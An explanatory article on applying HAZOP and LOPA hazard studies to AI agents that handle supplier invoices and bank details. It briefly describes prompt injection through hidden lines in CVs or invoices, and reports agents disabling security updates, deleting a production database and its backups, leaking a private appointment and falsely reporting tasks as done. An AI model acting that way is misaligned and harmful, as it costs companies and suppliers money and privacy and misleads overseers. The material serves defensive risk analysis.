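# Process hazard analysis for AI agents in business workflows

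## What process hazard analysis is and what an AI agent changes

Process hazard analysis (PHA) is a family of structured studies in which a team looks for ways an industrial process could cause serious loss and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two of these studies are most relevant here. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team asks how each part of a process could depart from what its designers intended. In a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the team takes one possible accident and estimates, to within about a factor of ten, whether the protection against it is enough.

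Both methods were developed for pipes, tanks and valves. Companies are now handing parts of their office work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools such as an email account, a database or a payment system. In an office, as in a chemical plant, a small deviation at one step can lead to a large loss several steps later.

### A tank that overfills

Process hazard analysis relies mainly on four terms, which a petrol tank can illustrate. The *hazard* is whatever can cause harm, in this case a few million litres of petrol. A *deviation* is a departure from the design intent, the written statement of what a step should do and within what limits. If the intent is to fill the tank to a marked level and stop, "level too high" is a deviation. The *consequence* is what follows if nothing intervenes. Here, petrol overflows, gives off vapour and may ignite. A *safeguard*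 is anything that prevents the deviation, stops it from causing loss or limits the loss. Examples include an alarm and a wall around the tank to hold a spill.

This accident happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators (the Competent Authority), describes it almost minute by minute. Tank 912 was filling overnight when its gauge stuck at 03:05. Petrol kept coming in while the control room screen showed a constant level. The tank had three alarms at successively higher levels, but none could sound because all three took their reading from the stuck gauge. A separate switch above them should have closed the inlet valves automatically. It needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, but the firm that installed it had left the padlock off, apparently believing it was meant to deter tampering.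 Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

By a simple count of devices, that tank had four safeguards against overfilling. The accident started when the gauge failed, three of the safeguards failed with it, and the fourth was already not working. Much of hazard analysis consists of learning to count only safeguards that work and that won't fail along with whatever starts the accident.

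### Where HAZOP and LOPA came from

HAZOP grew out of problems with new chemical plants in the 1960s, when Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British company, was scaling up its plants quickly and with mixed success. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of startup. Engineers in the company's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division took method study, a technique for questioning how people do a job, and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. Crawley dates this to 1964 and the first run of the full method to 1968. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, follow the safety writer Trevor Kletz in giving 1963, when a team of three met regularly over several months. Kletz introduced the name "HAZOP" only in 1983.

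The idea behind HAZOP has changed little. The team takes a description of what a step should achieve and applies guide words, which are prompts such as "no", "more" or "other than". Applying "more" to the level in a tank gives the deviation that occurred at Buncefield. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, how bad the result could be and what safeguards exist against it. This produces a list of scenarios. The team judges whether the safeguards in each scenario are sufficient, and two experienced teams may well judge differently.

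LOPA makes that judgment partly quantitative. *LOPA method*, published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, traces the idea of protective layers to an American trade association in the late 1980s. Several companies then developed their own versions during the 1990s, compared notes at a conference in 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book, which appeared in 2001. Two of the book's principal authors recount this history in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Engineers wanted the method partly to show when a plant had enough protection, because early standards for automatic shutdown systems would have required a minimum grade of system for a given consequence, with little regard for the plant's other protection.

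A LOPA examines one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs (the gauge sticks) and how likely each safeguard is to fail when needed, then checks whether the organisation will accept the resulting frequency of loss. The analyst gives credit only to independent protection layers, meaning safeguards that can stop the scenario alone, whatever caused it and whatever the other safeguards do. Bridges and colleagues treat independence as the fundamental rule. If the layers are not independent, the analyst cannot use LOPA and must turn to more laborious methods that model the shared failures. Buncefield's three alarms would have received no credit against a stuck gauge. The British standards that followed the accident, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, include an appendix on applying LOPA to storage tank overflows.

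LOPA does not replace the team. Bridges and colleagues think a good PHA team judges most scenarios very well without it, and they recommend it largely for consistency. LOPA also cannot reveal a scenario that the team missed.

### What US law requires

US law requires hazard analysis of dangerous chemical processes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, published its rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, in February 1992. According to Miller and Lakhani, the use of HAZOP then grew very rapidly.

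The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, begins before the study does. An employer must first write down how the process works, including its safe upper and lower limits and the consequences of going outside them. The employer then chooses one or more methods from a list that names HAZOP, along with checklists, fault trees and some others, or uses an appropriate equivalent. LOPA is not on the list. (It had no textbook until nine years after the rule.)

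Whatever the method, the analysis has to cover the hazards, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls and what happens when they fail, the siting of the facility, and human factors. It must also qualitatively evaluate the possible effects on employees. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the method. The employer has to resolve the team's recommendations promptly and document how. A team must revalidate the analysis at least every five years. A separate paragraph requires a review of most changes before anyone makes them.

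The rule applies to processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, subject to some exceptions. It does not cover office work such as accounting, but little of it depends on chemistry, and an organisation could adopt most of these requirements unchanged to study an office process.

### What an AI agent is

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the matching order, compares the bank details with those on file, updates the file if the supplier has changed banks, and schedules the payment. The company has written instructions in English instead of coding each decision. It has connected the model to the email, supplier and payment systems, and it lets the model choose which tool to call next.

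Six national cyber security agencies from five countries describe such systems in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one scenario, which resembles the invoice case, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

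An agent that can change bank details is hard to reconcile with that advice. Companies are still experimenting with autonomous agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a sharp rise in deployment during 2025 that continued into 2026. It also describes uncertainty about reliability as a barrier to adoption.

### How an agent differs from a valve

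A valve can fail in only a few ways, such as sticking open, sticking closed or leaking, and plants have records of how often it fails. Bridges and colleagues cite studies at several companies in which a pressure relief valve failed when needed with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. A conventional program is more complicated than a valve, but it usually does the same thing with the same input, and when it goes wrong a programmer can trace the fault to a line of code.

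With an agent, problems start with the instructions, because ordinary language leaves gaps that the agent has to fill. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Nothing has broken and the agent has met its stated goal, but it has deviated from an intent that nobody wrote down.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. They tested 15 models on general research-assistant tasks and on simulated customer service tasks with refunds and bookings. They ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed it. An agent's consistency on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that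 always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, including the newest, which date from mid-2026.

The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and separately made the tools fail at random with timeouts and error messages. Most of the agents coped well with the tool failures, though the simulated faults may have been too easy. Many did worse with the rewording. An engineer would expect roughly the opposite from equipment. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that every model it tested was sensitive to small changes of form that kept the meaning, and *perturber* (2026) cites a study in which such changes cut accuracy by up to 12%.

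This weakens an inference that plant engineers routinely make, that equipment which passes a test will work the next time it is needed. If an agent handles a thousand invoices correctly, that is good evidence that it will handle similar invoices correctly. But it is much less clear which invoices count as similar, because a difference that no clerk would notice may change the model's output.

An inconsistent agent can still repeat the same mistake across many cases. One model with one set of instructions handles every case, so if it tends to read a credit note as a bill, it will tend to do so for every supplier that sends credit notes. A bug in a conventional program can also repeat across cases, but the agent's mistake may be harder to find, because the agent can get some cases right and a reviewer who samples a handful may see only those. The cyber agencies add that agents can work faster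 than people can monitor them.

Text can also mislead an agent, and someone may write it for that purpose. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre traces this weakness to how language models work. With the right kind of query, database software keeps commands and data apart, so it never treats a customer's entry as a command. A language model receives text from the company and from strangers as a single stream and predicts what comes next. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. An invoice could similarly contain a hidden line about new bank details. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness, and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do whatever the agent's tools allow.

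That advice suits hazard analysis, in which analysts always look for the worst credible result. Frequency is harder to estimate. Maintenance records can show how often a gauge sticks, but a fraudster who finds wording that works on an agent will use it again the same day.

In the customer service tests, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that most rule violations were of low or moderate severity, and that recent models committed far fewer of them. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. These results come from only 26 tasks, and another AI model judged the violations, so they are a weak basis for estimating a failure rate. They do fit *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. An average success rate gives very little information about the catastrophic failures.

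### How far a workflow resembles a plant

The invoice process has steps in a known order, handovers between them, and limits such as a maximum payment or a list of approved suppliers. It resembles a batch process, in which operators follow a recipe one action at a time, more than a refinery running steadily. Crawley describes how HAZOP teams in the 1980s tended to study batch plants as if they ran continuously. They missed many possible outcomes because each step needed analysis as a separate action with its own guide words. The 2015 edition of a HAZOP guide that Crawley helped to write applied the method to a written procedure and found that the procedure itself was dangerous, so HAZOP is not limited to physical equipment.

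Office work lacks the physical constraints that slow failures in a plant and make them roughly predictable. Tank 912 held 6 million litres, and two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first spill. Engineers can say roughly how a pressure vessel will behave as the pressure climbs. According to Bridges and colleagues, large leaks are likely above twice the relief valve's setting, and a catastrophic rupture is likely only at three or four times the maximum working pressure. By contrast, an agent that drops the decimal point from an invoice for 4,000.00 pays 400,000, and the payment goes through as smoothly as the correct one would have. The error stops only at a limit that somebody has built, such as a cap in the payment system or the decision not to give the agent a payment tool.

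A wrong payment is also hard to notice. It appears as an ordinary line in a ledger, and in the cyber agencies' procurement scenario the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the action. At Buncefield, by contrast, tanker drivers and members of the public saw the white cloud and raised the alarm.

The losses are also harder to put on one scale. OSHA's rule is about injury to employees, whereas an invoice agent can lose money, disclose data or put the company in breach of a legal duty. Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others, which matters to the analysis. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but a supplier's records can't be made private again once they are public.

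HAZOP requires that a team can imagine the important ways a step can go wrong. LOPA requires a rough estimate of how often the step goes wrong, and safeguards that will not fail for the same reason. Valves and gauges mostly meet these requirements. Do the two methods still work when the component is an AI agent?

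## Mapping the workflow and deciding which losses are unacceptable

A hazard study can only examine work that someone has described, so the description must be ready before the team meets. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous sites, put complete and up-to-date information first among the things that make a HAZOP effective. For an AI agent, the company needs a map of the steps, a design intent for each step under study, and an inventory of what the agent can read, change and send. It also needs a table of the losses it will accept and how often, which it should finish before anyone estimates a frequency.

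### The payments agent

Take the company whose agent handles supplier invoices, now with figures attached. All of them are illustrative.

The agent handles 40,000 invoices a year, worth $100 million. Over 250 payment days, that averages 160 invoices and $400,000 a day. The agent also receives 300 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, a little more than one per payment day. The company owes its largest supplier $600,000 a month. The agent can read the mailbox and the purchase orders, edit supplier records and schedule payments.

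### Drawing the map

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a branch or a pause for human approval. The edges show how data or control passes between steps, and records shared by several steps appear separately.

A workflow map that shows only boxes and arrows would miss most design faults. Chen and colleagues collected 783 developer-reported faults from 13 software frameworks for building agents. In about three quarters of them, the layout looked correct but a step behaved wrongly. For example, two steps might write to the same record at once, and one would erase the other's work. The sample excludes errors by the model itself. The map should therefore note which inputs each step must have, what the step does when one is missing, and what happens if two copies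 of the agent edit the same supplier record.

The workflow map should also show more than one route, because a model that chooses which tool to call next can skip a step or act before checking a precondition. For example, the company expects the agent to match an invoice before paying it, but unless the payment system enforces that order, the agent can schedule a payment for an unmatched invoice.

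The map also needs to cover unusual days. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten oil and gas operators in the early 1990s. They found that companies varied in how they studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal running. In a payments workflow, the equivalents are month end, a new supplier's first invoice, and the morning after a three-day outage, when 480 invoices are waiting.

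Many workflow tools can export a design as a file, which makes a good first draft of the map. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 such files from the public templates of n8n, a platform on which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen, and found that human approval steps were relatively uncommon. The paper cautions that a file can show that a fallback branch exists but not whether it ever runs, so someone has to watch the real process. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a handbook for its contractors, tells the team to walk through the plant immediately before the analysis. An office team could watch the agent work through a batch of invoices in a test copy of the systems.

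### What the agent can actually do

An agent's credentials, the accounts and keys it logs in with, often let it do far more than its instructions call for. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database and every backup in seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The credential permitted the deletion, and the workflow had no confirmation step. The company recovered the data only from an internal snapshot that the agent had no information about. A map of the intended task would have shown no path from a configuration error to the backups.

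The inventory should therefore start from access rights. An engineer lists every tool and tries it with the agent's own credentials, again in a test copy. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each tool by whether it can read, write or execute, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes such labels optional, so the company will often have to write them itself.

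In the example, the instructions tell the agent to read invoices, let it change a supplier's bank details when the supplier asks, and limit payments to matched invoices. But its credential lets it read the whole accounts mailbox (including disputes and staff expenses), change any field in any supplier record, and schedule a payment of any amount to any supplier on file. The agent has no tool for sending email.

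Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Doshi and colleagues imagine a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though every tool has worked as designed. The payments agent's combination of permissions could lose more money, because it reads text from strangers, edits the account numbers used for payments, and sends the money.

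The company can act on some of this without a study. For example, if the agent doesn't need access to the staff expenses, the company can remove that access the same day.

### Choosing the nodes

Software developers call every step in a workflow a node, and by that definition the n8n templates average about 17 working nodes each. A HAZOP needs fewer, because many steps only move text around inside the agent, and a mistake there does no harm until the agent acts on it. A practical rule is to count each action that has effects outside the agent as a node. Sending a reply would count, but saving a draft for a person to check would not.

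The payments agent has three nodes: matching an invoice, changing bank details, and scheduling a payment. Matching is a node because it adds the invoice to the payment system's list of debts to pay. Reading the amount off the invoice is not a node, so the team treats a misread amount as a cause of a wrong match.

When a node covers too much, the team misses deviations. If the whole workflow were one node called "handle an invoice", the guide word "more" could mean a larger payment, a second payment, or changes to several supplier records instead of one. A team that had spent an hour on the first might never reach the third. *HAZOP Practices to Avoid*, a note by the process safety consultancy Primatech, says the design intent should be more or less the same throughout a node. Changing bank details and paying an invoice have different intents, so they need separate nodes.

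Nodes that are too small make the study tedious, and the Department of Energy warns that they can separate a cause from its consequence. If "read the amount" and "send the payment" were separate nodes, the team would see a misplaced decimal point but no loss at the first, and a payment that matched the record at the second.

Small nodes also take time. Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, reports an offshore HAZOP that covered 24 nodes in about 58 hours, or nearly two and a half hours each. Five earlier studies that Turner cites averaged about three hours a node, with the first taking twice as long. At three hours each, the three payment nodes would take about nine hours, and 17 nodes would take more than fifty. These are rough estimates, since an invoice step may well go faster than a section of an oil platform. The Department of Energy considers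 it safer to have too many nodes than too few, because the team is less likely to miss a scenario.

Some scenarios will cross nodes however the leader divides the work. For example, a false account number causes no loss until the next payment, which may be weeks away. Primatech recommends adding one or more global nodes that cover the entire process, and the payments team should finish by following the whole path from incoming email to outgoing payment.

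### Writing the design intent

"Pay suppliers correctly" is too vague to serve as a design intent, because a team cannot say exactly what would count as a deviation from it. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives a more useful form, developed for robots that assist people. For each task, the analyst writes down what must be true before it starts, when it ends, and throughout. When a robot helps a patient to stand, for example, the patient must start seated with the robot in front, end up standing, and hold both handles throughout. That task had nine such conditions, and Guiochet applied six guide words to each, which gave 54 possible deviations, so it helps to keep the list of conditions short.

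The same form works for the payments agent. These intents are illustrative:

| Node | True before | True after | True throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice | The invoice comes from a supplier on file and refers to an open order | The invoice is on the payment list once, with the right supplier, amount and currency | The agent follows no instructions that it finds in the invoice |
| Changing bank details | The supplier itself has asked for the change | That supplier's record holds the new account, and nothing else has changed | The old details remain recoverable |
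| Scheduling a payment | The invoice is on the payment list and unpaid | The payment system holds one payment, for the listed amount, to the supplier's own account | The agent schedules nothing that is not on the list |

The wording matters most in the last row. If the intent were to pay "the account on file", a payment to a fraudster would meet it once the fraudster had changed the file.

### Who must attend

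The NSW Department of Planning recommends a team of about five to eight people, including engineers, managers and operating staff. Six people could be enough for a payments study: a leader, two accounts clerks, the engineer who maintains the agent, the administrator of the payment system, and the finance director.

The leader should have no stake in the agent. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, rule out anyone with responsibility for the process. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP Failure*, wants an expert in the method who has the stamina to give the last guide word the same care as the first, and leaves expertise in the design to the rest of the team. In New South Wales, when a HAZOP is a condition of planning consent, the company typically needs government approval for its choice of leader. A company studying its own agent has no such check, so it should at least choose a leader from outside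 the project. According to Primatech, the leader usually prepares the list of nodes before the study starts, which gives the leader a lot of influence over what the team will find.

The clerks know things that the map leaves out, such as which supplier always sends its invoice twice. Bridges and colleagues advise putting very experienced operations and maintenance staff on the team. This becomes difficult once an agent has replaced the people who did the work. For a new plant with no operators yet, the Department of Energy suggests borrowing someone from a similar plant. A company could likewise bring in a clerk from another division or one who has moved to a different job.

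The engineers have to include someone who controls the access rights, because the person who wrote the agent's instructions may not know what its credentials allow.

The finance director attends because the team needs someone who can refuse the deployment. Doshi and colleagues accept that some settings are too dangerous for an agent, and a team without that authority can only recommend more safeguards. The Department of Energy's handbook treats management's approval of the final report as a commitment to carry out every action in it. However, the handbook also says that a HAZOP succeeds only if members feel free to express their views, and a clerk may hesitate to criticise a project the finance director favours. A reasonable compromise is for the director to set the tolerable frequencies at the start, stay away from the node-by-node discussion, and return to hear the findings.

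### Setting the tolerable frequencies

The team first needs a list of possible losses. Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For example, a supplier values prompt payment and privacy, so the losses are a missing payment and a disclosure of private information. LOPA can include losses like these. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of conditional modifiers* allows consequences to range from injury to environmental damage and business impact, provided they match the method used to estimate the risk.

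Each loss needs a precise definition. Bridges and colleagues often see LOPAs that define the consequence poorly, so the safeguards do not quite match it. The example counts all money that wrongly leaves the company's account, even if the bank later recovers it, because recovery is a safeguard that the team should judge separately.

The company then decides how often it would accept a loss of each size. All the entries here are illustrative:

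| Tolerable at most | Money | Data | Legal | Personal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $5,000 to $50,000 | One supplier's bank details disclosed | A contract dispute | A sole trader receives a payment a week late |
| Once in 10 years | $50,000 to $500,000 | Up to 100 suppliers' details disclosed | A breach that the company must report to a regulator | A sole trader cannot pay rent or wages |
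| Once in 100 years | Above $500,000 | The whole supplier file disclosed | A prosecution | A sole trader loses the business |
| Once in 10,000 years | No entry | No entry | No entry | Someone suffers physical injury, for instance after the disclosure of a home address |

In the money column, a loss ten times as large is allowed a tenth as often, so the lower edge of each band times its frequency limit is $5,000 a year. A company that could be bankrupted by a single large loss should lower the limits more steeply as losses grow, and one that could lose tens of millions at once should add more bands.

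The limits in the table apply to one scenario at a time. Ten scenarios that each just met the 100-year limit would together produce a loss above $500,000 about once in ten years. Primatech argues that limits for single scenarios are meaningful only if the company derives them from the total risk it will accept. Chemical companies commonly divide the total by ten to leave room for other scenarios. Process Improvement Institute's *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site* defends a similar pair of limits, once in 1,000 years for a scenario and once in 100 years for a site, even where the site has 1,000 scenarios. Adding up the scenario limits at such a site would predict an accident every year. The institute, a consultancy, says that real plants have far fewer accidents than this because analysts choose cautious figures throughout. Nobody has the records to show that estimates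 for AI agents are also too high, so a company with many scenarios should add up their estimated frequencies.

The table has to come before the results because the people who want the agent will otherwise be tempted to choose a limit that the results already meet. Suppose the team estimates that a fraudster will obtain more than $500,000 about once in 30 years. If the company has already set a limit of once in 100 years, it has to add protection, but if it has set no limit, the finance director can decide that once in 30 years is acceptable. Nobody will know whether the director would have accepted that frequency before seeing the estimate, and the decision would be easy to defend because LOPA gives only a rough estimate. The company may revise a limit later, but it should record the reason and apply the new limit to every scenario.

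### How firms justify their figures

Companies often set their risk limits badly. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), written by British consultants who review hazard studies, reports that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes have limits orders of magnitude apart, with little explanation. The consultants also object to using a single corporate chart for safety, environmental and financial risk, because it is hard to calibrate for all three. This is a good reason to set each column of the payments table separately.

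Stanley and colleagues base their own method on a figure from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. HSE guidance extends this to other accidents by making the frequency limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths. For one death, the limit is $50 \times 1/5{,}000 = 1/100$, or once in 100 years. Risks are "broadly acceptable" when they are a hundred times lower, at once in 10,000 years. For an existing site, Stanley and colleagues take the midpoint between these two frequencies on a logarithmic scale, once in 1,000 years, and divide by ten to allow for other scenarios, which gives a limit of once in 10,000 years for an accident that kills one person. For a new site, they start from the broadly acceptable frequency and arrive at once in 100,000 years for a death,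 or once in 10,000 for an injury. The last row of the payments table uses that figure.

The main merit of this derivation is that a reader can disagree with any step. The $500,000 limit needs a similar derivation. The finance director might start from the largest loss the company could absorb without borrowing, or from what it lost to fraud and error when clerks did the work. Experience cannot confirm the limit afterwards. Rushton and colleagues point out that even about fifteen years of satisfactory running would not show that a plant's automatic shutdown is good enough, because the failures that matter are so rare.

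A very strict limit can be the wrong choice. *The Impact of the Tolerable Event Frequency* (2022), which compares limits across several petrochemical cases, warns that a limit set too low burdens operations and misdirects resources. If the accounts department has to check every $50 invoice by hand, it will have less time to check the largest supplier's bank details.

### Harm to people outside the company

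The company saves money by using the agent, and it uses the table to decide how often a supplier will go unpaid as a result. The supplier gets little of the saving and has not agreed to the table. A missing $20,000 payment falls in the lowest money band but could be several months' income for a sole trader.

British chemical companies have official limits to work from when they decide which losses are unacceptable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, however many other people share the risk. Stanley and colleagues say that major hazard sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as the HSE's. Even below the limit, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate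 to the benefit. But a company with a payments agent is unlikely to find an official limit for misdirected payments or leaked addresses.

The method of Doshi and colleagues lists outsiders' losses but leaves the developers to decide which are important enough to address. Consulting the outsiders would go further. OSHA's rule, as published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires employers to consult employees on how a hazard analysis is conducted and to let them see it. A company could likewise show suppliers the rows that concern them.

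The company can also promise to pay again immediately whenever a payment is misdirected. The company then bears most of the loss, and it is entitled to decide how much of its own money to risk. But it cannot undo the disclosure of a home address. If the agent does not need addresses to pay invoices, the company should remove the agent's access to them instead of setting an acceptable rate of leaks.

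## Searching each step for deviations with guide words

Once the company has its map, its design intents and its limits on losses, the team can begin the HAZOP. The usual reference for the procedure is the international standard IEC 61882, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology.)

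### The loop

At each node, the team works through the same steps:

1. Read out the design intent.
2. Pick a parameter, meaning a feature of the step that the intent covers. For a pipe, this could be flow or pressure. For an agent, it could be the record that the agent edits.
3. Combine the parameter with a guide word to get a deviation. "Flow" and "no" give "no flow".
4. Ask what could cause the deviation.
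5. Ask what would follow if no safeguard worked.
6. List the safeguards that already exist.
7. Decide whether to recommend an action, and name the person who will carry it out.

The team repeats steps 3 to 7 for each guide word, then moves to the next parameter. IEC also allows a team to apply one guide word to all the parameters in turn, and expects the same results in principle.

The team considers a deviation's consequence before its safeguards because people tend to dismiss a deviation they think an alarm would catch. Feltoe wants the design engineer to assume the safeguards have failed, identify the hazards, and only then assess the safeguards.

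At the payments company, the intent for changing bank details begins with the condition that the supplier itself has asked for the change. The leader combines the parameter "source of the instruction" with the guide word "other than", which gives a request from someone other than the supplier. A clerk suggests that the cause could be a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The consequence is that the supplier's next payment goes to the thief. The engineer points out that the agent checks the sender's address against the one on file, but a message from a stolen mailbox would pass. The team therefore recommends that a clerk phone the supplier before any change.

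The team should not stop to design the phone call. IEC does not treat developing remedies as a primary aim of the meeting, and Feltoe describes problem solving as a common reason studies run out of time. If a solution is obvious and everyone agrees, the recorder writes it down. Otherwise, the recorder notes an action for someone to find one.

### The standard guide words

IEC's standard gives seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. All the examples here are about the agent that changes bank details.

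| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | The agent leaves the record unchanged |
| More | A quantity is too high | The agent makes the same change twice |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The agent saves an account number with a digit missing |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something added | The agent edits a second supplier's record too |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | The agent saves the new account number but keeps the old bank code |
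| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | The agent puts an old account back |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | The agent acts on a request from a thief |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The agent makes the change today, though the supplier asked for it next month |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The agent makes the change a week after the old account has closed |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | The agent changes the account and then checks who asked |
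| After | Too late in the sequence | The agent changes the account when the day's payments have already gone |

A leader may add guide words, as long as the team has them before the examination starts. Palmer and Chung's *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies* lists four extra guide words: quicker, slower, repeated and opposite. "Repeated" suits agents well, because an agent that gets no reply from a tool may call it again. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, among others, has proposed guide words specifically for AI.

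Guide words are there to make people think of things they otherwise wouldn't, so it doesn't matter much which word leads the team to a hazard. If "more" makes a clerk think of a second supplier, the recorder can write that down and the team can move on. Crawley describes a team investigating a water tank that had collapsed on an offshore platform. The team had rejected one explanation after another when a guide word led one member to reason aloud, slowly, that water could collect at the end of the vent pipe. The water had sealed the vent, so a vacuum formed in the tank. Crawley doubts that an ordinary HAZOP would have found this before the accident.

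### Why each action needs its own guide words

Palmer and Chung apply guide words to the operating instructions of a batch process as well as to its flows and pressures, because each instruction changes the state of the plant and the effect of a mistake depends on what has already happened. In a plant that runs continuously, a deviation such as "no flow" means the same thing at any time. The payments workflow is more like a batch process.

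Their example is a procedure for filling a reactor to 30% of its volume. The operator opens a valve on the inlet side of a pump, starts the pump, opens a valve on the outlet side, waits for the level to reach 30%, closes the outlet valve, stops the pump and closes the inlet valve. Applying "no" to each of the seven instructions gives seven faulty procedures, each missing one instruction. If the operator forgets the first instruction, the pump runs against a closed valve and the reactor stays empty. Applying "before" moves an instruction earlier, so the pump might start before the inlet valve is open. A program called CHECKOP generates these faulty procedures, simulates each one and prints warnings.

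Changing bank details is also a procedure, with five actions. The agent reads the request, finds the supplier's record, compares the sender's address with the one on file, saves the new account, and adds the change to a list for the clerks. Leaving out one action at a time gives five faulty procedures. If the agent skips the address check, any stranger can redirect a payment. The clerks won't know about the change if the agent doesn't add it to their list.

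Changes in order are harder to study than omissions. Palmer and Chung could not say how far an instruction should move, and they warn that even a single action has a huge number of possible variations. The agent's five actions can occur in 120 orders. Most of these don't matter, because only saving the account changes where money goes, so the team can ask which of the other actions might wrongly happen before or after the save. An address check that comes after the save does no harm if the two are a second apart and a failed check undoes the change, but it could be expensive if the agent stops between them and the payment run starts.

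CHECKOP uses only "no", "before" and "after", so the faulty procedures it generates only omit or reorder written instructions. An agent is also more likely than an operator with a checklist to do something that isn't in the procedure, such as merging two supplier records that look like duplicates. "As well as" and "other than" therefore deserve more time in a study of an agent.

### Choosing parameters for an agent

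Parameters such as flow, pressure, temperature and level are of little use in an accounts department. IEC's standard can still be applied to office work, because it counts data and software as material and allows a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract to be studied. For computer systems it suggests communication, interfaces and data processing, but these are too general to help a clerk think of deviations.

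Guiochet's method for studying how people and robots interact is a closer model. It treats each exchange as a message with five features: its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, the condition for sending it, and its contents. An agent's tool call is also a message to another system, and it can go to the wrong receiver, never arrive, or be sent more often than intended, all of which are on Guiochet's list of deviations.

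Eight parameters cover most of what an agent does in a workflow:

| Parameter | Intent when changing bank details | Guide words worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Replace one account with another | As well as, part of, other than |
| Source of the instruction | The supplier | No, other than |
| Data read | The new account details in the request | No, part of, other than |
| Record acted on | That supplier's record only | No, as well as, reverse, other than |
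| Amount | Does not apply | None |
| Number of repetitions | Once | More |
| Timing | After the check, on the date the supplier gave | Early, late, before, after |
| Report of what was done | Every change made, and nothing else | No, as well as, other than |

The source has its own row because a correctly worded request from the wrong person is the most expensive deviation at this node, and a team that considered only the wording would miss it. The report also has its own row because a language model may describe a task as finished when it isn't. "Amount" isn't useful here, but it would be the most important parameter at the node for scheduling a payment.

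Eight parameters and eleven guide words make 88 combinations, and this table keeps 20 of them. Leaving cells empty is normal. Crawley's example for offshore drilling has 15 parameters and 7 guide words, and fills about 40 of the 105 cells. If the payments team spends three hours on the node, it has nine minutes for each of the 20 combinations, but would have only about two minutes for each if it covered all 88.

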